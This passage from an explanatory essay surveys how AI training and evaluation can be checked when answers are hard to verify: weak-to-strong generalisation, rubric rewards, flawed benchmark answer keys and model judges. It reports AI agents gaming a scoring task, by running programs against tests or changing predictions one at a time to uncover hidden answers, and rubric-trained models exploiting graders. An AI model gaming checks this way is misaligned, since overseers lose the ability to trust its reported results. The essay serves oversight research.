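Burns and colleagues studied transfer by letting a weak model stand in for human raters. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it often got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. If the student outperforms the small model that supervised it, that is weak-to-strong generalisation. Its measure is the performance gap recovered:

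$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

A student can only beat its supervisor by disagreeing with it. On 100 new yes-or-no questions, a score of 72% could come about like this:

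| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Supervisor wrong (40) | 18 | 22 |

This student corrects 18 of the supervisor's mistakes, copies 22 and adds six of its own.

The original results date from 2023 and used models up to GPT-4:

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
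| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some closer to the student's level |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The preference task had the worst results, which is discouraging because predicting preferences is a reward model's job. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues got much better results by adding a training term that favoured the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the widest gap between supervisor and student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Without the term, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned their supervisors' mistakes.

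Burns and colleagues warned that future models may find it harder to outperform their supervisors. The large models in their experiments had probably seen people answer similar questions in their training text, which won't be true of questions beyond human ability. They also hadn't learned to imitate small models, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

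Another approach is to train only on easy questions with correct labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared this with training on hard questions, mainly using Llama 2. Easy examples usually provided 70–100% of the improvement that hard ones did, sometimes with as few as ten examples. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On university-level science questions, US eighth-grade examples provided 74% of the improvement and third-grade examples provided 57%.

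Ten school questions can't teach a model university physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that these examples mostly drew out knowledge the model already had. That is encouraging for questions whose answers are in the training text. But they tested only questions with known answers, and they caution that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

### Agents that improved the score

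Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to look for better ways to train a student on a weak supervisor's labels. Two people first spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which they hadn't used to develop it. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

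Wen, Qiu and colleagues give reasons for caution about the 97% in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. The student and supervisor models were also small. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

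The agents also showed how a model can be skilled without pursuing the aim it was given. On the coding task, they were supposed to use the weak model's labels to train the student to judge programs, but some ran the programs against tests instead. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answer. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They recognised the entries as cheating, and disqualified them, because they understood what a proper solution would involve. They might not recognise cheating on a task that people understand less well.

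### Rubrics as a middle way

A grader can sometimes check parts of an answer that nobody can check as a whole. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this to train models on open-ended medical and scientific questions. A language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a good reference answer. Another model marks each new answer against the rubric, and the mark becomes the reward. Developers usually add up the points, as HealthBench does, but Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark.

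A model trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 31.7% when the grader had only the reference answer and 23.9% when it had neither. A model trained with rubrics written by people scored about the same, at 34.8%. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so part of the gain could come from practice at satisfying rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by grading medical answers in two ways. One score used HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. The other used separate criteria from physicians for whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as stating clearly that a patient needs emergency care.

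| Small model (Qwen3-4B) | Detailed rubrics | Physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on summed rubric points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed points wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Points for easy criteria had made up for the missing decision. In the invented fever rubric from earlier, an answer that left out the warning signs would still score 11 out of 17, or 65%. If the warning signs and the question about the child's weight earned points only when an answer included both, the same answer would score 4 out of 17, or 24%. The third row of the table shows the result of grouping criteria this way and adding conditions under which a whole group fails. This helped, but the model still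 did much worse on the physicians' criteria than it had before any training.

Training with rubrics also introduces errors that no criterion penalizes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.2% of the points in its rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Training made the answers longer and increased the number of false claims. Three strong models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged medical answers with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

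A weak grader adds its own mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini marked the medical answers during training, it often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or only mentioned the right general topic. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in training and 65% by the end. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned points by claiming to be correct.

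Models did nearly all of this judging, so physicians might be less harsh. The damage also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing, but they disagreed about science. Still, the medical result gives reason for caution about transfer, because the model improved on the parts a grader could check and got worse at the decision that mattered.

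### Could anyone confirm that it worked?

Researchers noticed that decline because physicians had written separate criteria for the decision. Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens when an AI agent has to do a task that nobody can reliably judge, such as designing an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. A developer might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest. But its predictions can be checked only against those tests, and if the tests measure honesty badly, accurate predictions are little evidence that its designs would work. To confirm that the skill transferred, the developer would still have to judge the designs, which people can't do reliably.

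The same problem affects the performance gap recovered, since all three scores in the formula require correct answers. If researchers had no correct answers and graded the student in the worked example against its supervisor's labels, the student would score 76%, because it agrees with the supervisor on 54 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. A student that copied every mistake would score 100%, even though only 60% of its answers would be correct.

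Bowkis and colleagues claim only that nobody can measure the transfer directly, and they accept that a good enough theory of generalisation could predict it. Researchers could develop such a theory on tasks with known answers, use it to predict how well training on one task will carry over to another, and check the predictions against the results. If the predictions held up across many subjects and widening gaps in difficulty, it would be reasonable to rely on them somewhat beyond the tasks anyone could check. Scientists often extend well-tested theories to cases nobody has observed.

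No existing theory comes close to this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer could measure the disagreement without an answer key, but would still need to know that the assumptions held. Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why recovery was so much worse for preferences than for language benchmarks, and the agents' second-best method worked on mathematics but harmed coding. Researchers found both differences by checking against known answers, and for now they would have to find others the same way.

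Researchers can also use later outcomes to confirm transfer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest comparing training tasks by how well the resulting models do on research finished after their training data ends. Older, weaker models are useful because more results have come out since their data ended. The method needs no theory, but it works only for questions that eventually get an answer.

### How far away the checkable tasks are

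Checkable tasks that closely resemble work on a large program include smaller programs with thorough tests, programs with planted bugs, and specifications for which a machine can check a proof. A developer could also confirm the transfer by paying engineers to audit a random sample of the large programs in full. If the model did well on programs of 1,000 lines, the developer could repeat the audit at 10,000 before trusting it with longer ones. So for large programs, the objection from Bowkis and colleagues is mostly about cost.

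What the model learns to aim for is a bigger worry than how skilled it becomes. Because tests miss some faults, a model trained on them may learn to pass tests instead of writing correct programs. An auditor who looks only for the faults that the tests cover wouldn't notice. Memory errors like the one in Bun, which depend on how distant parts of a program interact, may also be too rare in small programs for a model to learn to avoid them.

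For an experimental treatment, the nearest checkable task is predicting the results of completed trials that the model hasn't seen. Training on those results would reward a model for a well-founded doubt that most cardiologists didn't share, whereas training on physicians' ratings would teach it to repeat the physicians' probabilities. Enough past trials might also teach a model how often drugs that improve a measurement fail to save lives.

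The main weakness of training a model on past trials is that its forecasts may not transfer to new drugs. Companies run trials mainly on treatments they already think are promising, so the results are less informative about ideas that nobody has pursued, and a drug that works in an unfamiliar way may not resemble any in the record. A developer could find out how much this matters by comparing the model's forecasts with the results of new trials, though this would take years and would cover only treatments that somebody tests.

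Philosophy also has checkable tasks, such as deciding whether an argument is valid or finding a planted fallacy, but they are much further from the questions in dispute. A model that judges validity perfectly could still be unable to choose between the two valid arguments about the pig experiments, because they differ in their moral principles. Some of the language benchmarks Burns and colleagues used were about ethics, but a student model that recovers the whole gap on those has learned to match the benchmark's labels, and the original question was whether those labels are right.

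Later outcomes don't help either, because no event will show whether the experiments are wrong. A theory of generalisation could still apply, but researchers would have tested it only in subjects with known answers. They would have to trust it in a subject where they could never find out that it had failed.

The prospects are better if correctness depends on what people would conclude after careful reflection, as in Carlsmith's standard. Researchers could then train a model to predict how people's views change after a month of reading and discussion, since they can observe those changes, and test whether the predictions hold up over a year. The model would also learn to predict changes caused by the order of the reading list, so the researchers would have to decide which changes counted as reflection.

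## Measuring models when the answer key cannot be trusted

Researchers can test debate, critiques and transfer only against an answer key. Experts usually write the key, and they sometimes get hard questions wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and its key is wrong on ten of them. Three models take the test:

| Model | Matches the key where it is right (90) | Matches the key where it is wrong (10) | Score | Truly correct |
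|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Repeats all the experts' mistakes | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Weaker, but shares most of their mistakes | 82 | 9 | 91% | 83% |

The perfect model loses ten marks for being right, and a model that gets 17 questions wrong beats it.

In general, if a share $e$ of the key is wrong, then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the questions with a correct key, and $m$ is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the others. On a yes-or-no test, any mistake on those other questions matches the key. On an open-ended test a model would rarely hit on the same wrong answer by luck, so a high $m$ suggests that it has seen the key or shares the experts' misconceptions. If 10% of a key is wrong and a model scores 95%, $m$ must be at least one half, and somebody should find out why.

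A few wrong answers in the key hardly matter when models score 30% and differ by ten points, but they matter a lot once the best models score close to the maximum and differ by only two or three points.

### What auditors found in expert-written tests

Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. They had the questions answered by other specialists in the same field, who matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields matched it 34% of the time, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Non-experts could hardly have checked this key. Specialists could, but even with their clear mistakes set aside they disagreed with it on about a quarter of the questions, and that figure doesn't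 show whether they or the key were wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions. To make it too hard for the models of the time, its makers accepted a question only if leading models failed it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse, the developer of Robin, noticed errors while testing its literature-search agents on the exam and then audited the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used one of those agents, Crow, and independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how the question was interpreted.

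The original reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, also offered a bounty for reporting major errors, but many evidently remained.

The rule of accepting only questions that models failed probably raised the share with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models can correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The models fail 190 of the sound questions. They are also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The finished test has about 240 questions, and the share with a wrong key has risen from 5% to about 21%.

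The organisers later checked a similar group of questions themselves and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted as a dispute. The error rate therefore depends partly on the rule for counting disputes. Published research is also an imperfect standard, since an answer key that correctly called elastic stockings useless before the stroke trial would have failed an audit against it.

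FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, should have been easier to get right, because a mathematician with enough time can work out the answer. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. That estimate was far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly, and the corrected version came out on 12 June:

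| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports the corrections and removals, and also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, so the second reviewers may not have had enough time. Large programs pose the same difficulty, and the audits of SWE-bench had similar results.

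According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores went up after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The ranking probably held because no model reproduced the wrong answers, in which case $m$ in the formula is close to zero for all of them and every score shrinks by about the same proportion. A company using the uncorrected scores could still have identified the best model fairly reliably, but it would have badly underestimated how good that model was.

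AI was useful in both audits because it could check every question, which experts had not had time to do. But an AI auditor can make the same mistakes it is looking for. Suppose auditors of the yes-or-no test recheck only the questions on which a model disagrees with the key. They find all ten errors with the perfect model, one with the weaker model, and none with the model that repeats the experts' mistakes. Correcting an error also raises the score of the model that flagged it. Here too, people should check a random sample of the questions the model didn't flag.

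In mathematics, answers can sometimes be checked without an answer key. Epoch AI has assembled 68 problems whose solutions models must write in Lean, a language in which a machine can check proofs. This method still depends on the formal statement of each problem being correct, and AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements.

### Letting a model do the marking

A judge model that marks answers against its own solutions is also an unreliable answer key. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and five more, and model B on the same 80 and 15 more. The judge gives A 95 marks and B only 85, because a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues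 had Llama 3 judge the ten best models on a general knowledge benchmark. The judge was 79% accurate, but its ranking was still far from the correct one.

High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If a judge matches the truth in a share $r$ of cases, and nobody knows which model its errors favour, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For an agreement rate of 85%, like GPT-4's on the benchmark that Huyen describes, the gap must exceed 30 points. The errors may also favour the judge's own answers, since the same research, cited by Huyen, found that GPT-4 favoured its own by about 10% and an early Claude model by 25%.

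A developer can correct for a judge's bias by having experts mark some of the same answers. If the judge marks $N$ answers and both the judge and the experts mark another $n$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde{s}_j\big)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ the experts' (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers, but on 200 others it approves 82% and the experts only 74%, the estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

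The catch is that 200 expert verdicts measure the correction only roughly. Dorner and colleagues show that even the best unbiased method can't stretch the experts' verdicts by more than a factor of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case $\tau$ can't exceed 2. A thousand expert verdicts plus a million from the judge are worth at most 2,000 expert verdicts.

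In their experiments the gain was often well below a factor of two, and it clearly exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit is higher for a better judge, rising to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. It needn't apply where marking an answer is much easier than producing one. But it does apply to human judges, so if the majority verdict of ordinary raters is less accurate than the model, their ratings can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

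All of this assumes that the experts are right. So does *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of five ways to have a model mark open-ended answers. It compared the models' marks with experts' marks on argumentative essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of responses that tested models' safeguards. Giving the model a single rubric and asking for a mark worked best, reducing the average distance from the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria, generally did worse.

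In several cases the single-rubric grader also agreed with the experts at least as closely as non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost, though Dev and colleagues describe that comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. Their results are a good reason to use a model instead of non-experts to grade essays and similar work. But the study scored graders on how closely they agreed with the experts, so a grader that noticed an expert's mistake would have scored worse.

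### Looking for contradictions

Evaluators can detect some errors without an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests a model with related questions whose true answers must be consistent with each other, even if nobody knows what they are. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

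They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the rating by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% by more than 0.5. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. When they searched for bad positions deliberately instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many, so a low failure rate on random questions is less reassuring than it seems.

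The older language models in the study did much worse. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

Contradictions give a lower bound on a model's error rate, as disagreements do for raters. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so a model that contradicts itself on 12% of separate pairs of questions gets at least 6% of the answers wrong.

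Consistency checks can't put an upper limit on how many errors a model makes. A chess program that called every position a draw would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' chess checks. A model that recommended encainide no matter how a doctor worded the question would also be consistent. Training a model to avoid contradictions could make it less accurate, because the training can remove a contradiction by changing the correct answer to match the wrong one.

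Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists. If the right answer depends on a person's standpoint, a model that approves of the pig experiments in one conversation and condemns them in the next may only have changed standpoint. An evaluator can still report that as instability. But a strict utilitarian and a strict defender of animal rights could both pass every check, so an evaluator can't use consistency to choose between them.

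### Waiting for the outcome

For code and medicine, an evaluator can record a verdict now and score it later. Six months after engineers merge a change, the evaluator can count how often it caused a crash, needed a fix or appeared in a security notice. People found the 19 regressions in Bun when they ran the program. For a treatment, the evaluator can record predictions about a trial from a model and a panel of physicians, then compute their Brier scores when the results are released.

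These scores are lopsided because people mostly try what somebody has approved. Fluri and colleagues mention that when a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. A patch that reviewers reject never runs, and a drug that everyone dismisses never reaches a trial. Outcomes can therefore reveal false approvals once somebody notices the fault, but they rarely reveal good answers that raters rejected.

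The model will often be obsolete by the time the results are in, but the results are still useful because developers can also use them to check how accurate the raters were. If a panel approved 30% of the claims that later proved false, a developer has some idea of how far to trust that panel's judgments of the next model.

No comparable date exists for the moral question about the pigs, only for the factual predictions in an answer.

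### What an evaluator can report

A score alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. *EuroExec* (2026), a test in which experts judged models' answers about business decisions, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of model judges, discloses that no human audited any scoring decision. More evaluations should include a disclosure like this, which takes one sentence.

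For a large program, a fuller report might look like this invented one:

| | |
|---|---|
| Who judged | Six engineers who had never worked on the program |
| Time and aids | 40 minutes per change, with tests and an AI critic |
| Changes approved | 72% of 1,000 |
| Correct changes approved | 90%, on changes that other engineers had audited in full |
| False approvals | 15 of 50 changes with planted faults (30%) |
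| Nobody checked | Faults that depend on timing |

The false approval rate makes it possible to estimate $b$, the share of changes that are really correct, from the 72% approval rate. Solving $0.9b + 0.3(1-b) = 0.72$ gives a $b$ of 70%. Because the false approval rate was measured on only 50 planted faults, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, which would put $b$ anywhere from about 75% down to 61%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than a model's own. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both approval rates in its estimates when the judge is a model, and notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rougher corrections.

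Completed trials would give similar rates for physicians, and planted fallacies would do so for philosophers, but only for the kinds of error that someone knew how to confirm or plant.

A model's average accuracy should exclude claims that nobody could check. If 150 of the 200 claims in a medical test can be checked against good published trials and the other 50 concern trials still under way, the evaluator can report accuracy on the 150 and list the 50 with the dates their results are due. For disputed moral questions, the evaluator should give no accuracy figure but can report how often the model took each side and whether rewording the question changed its answer.
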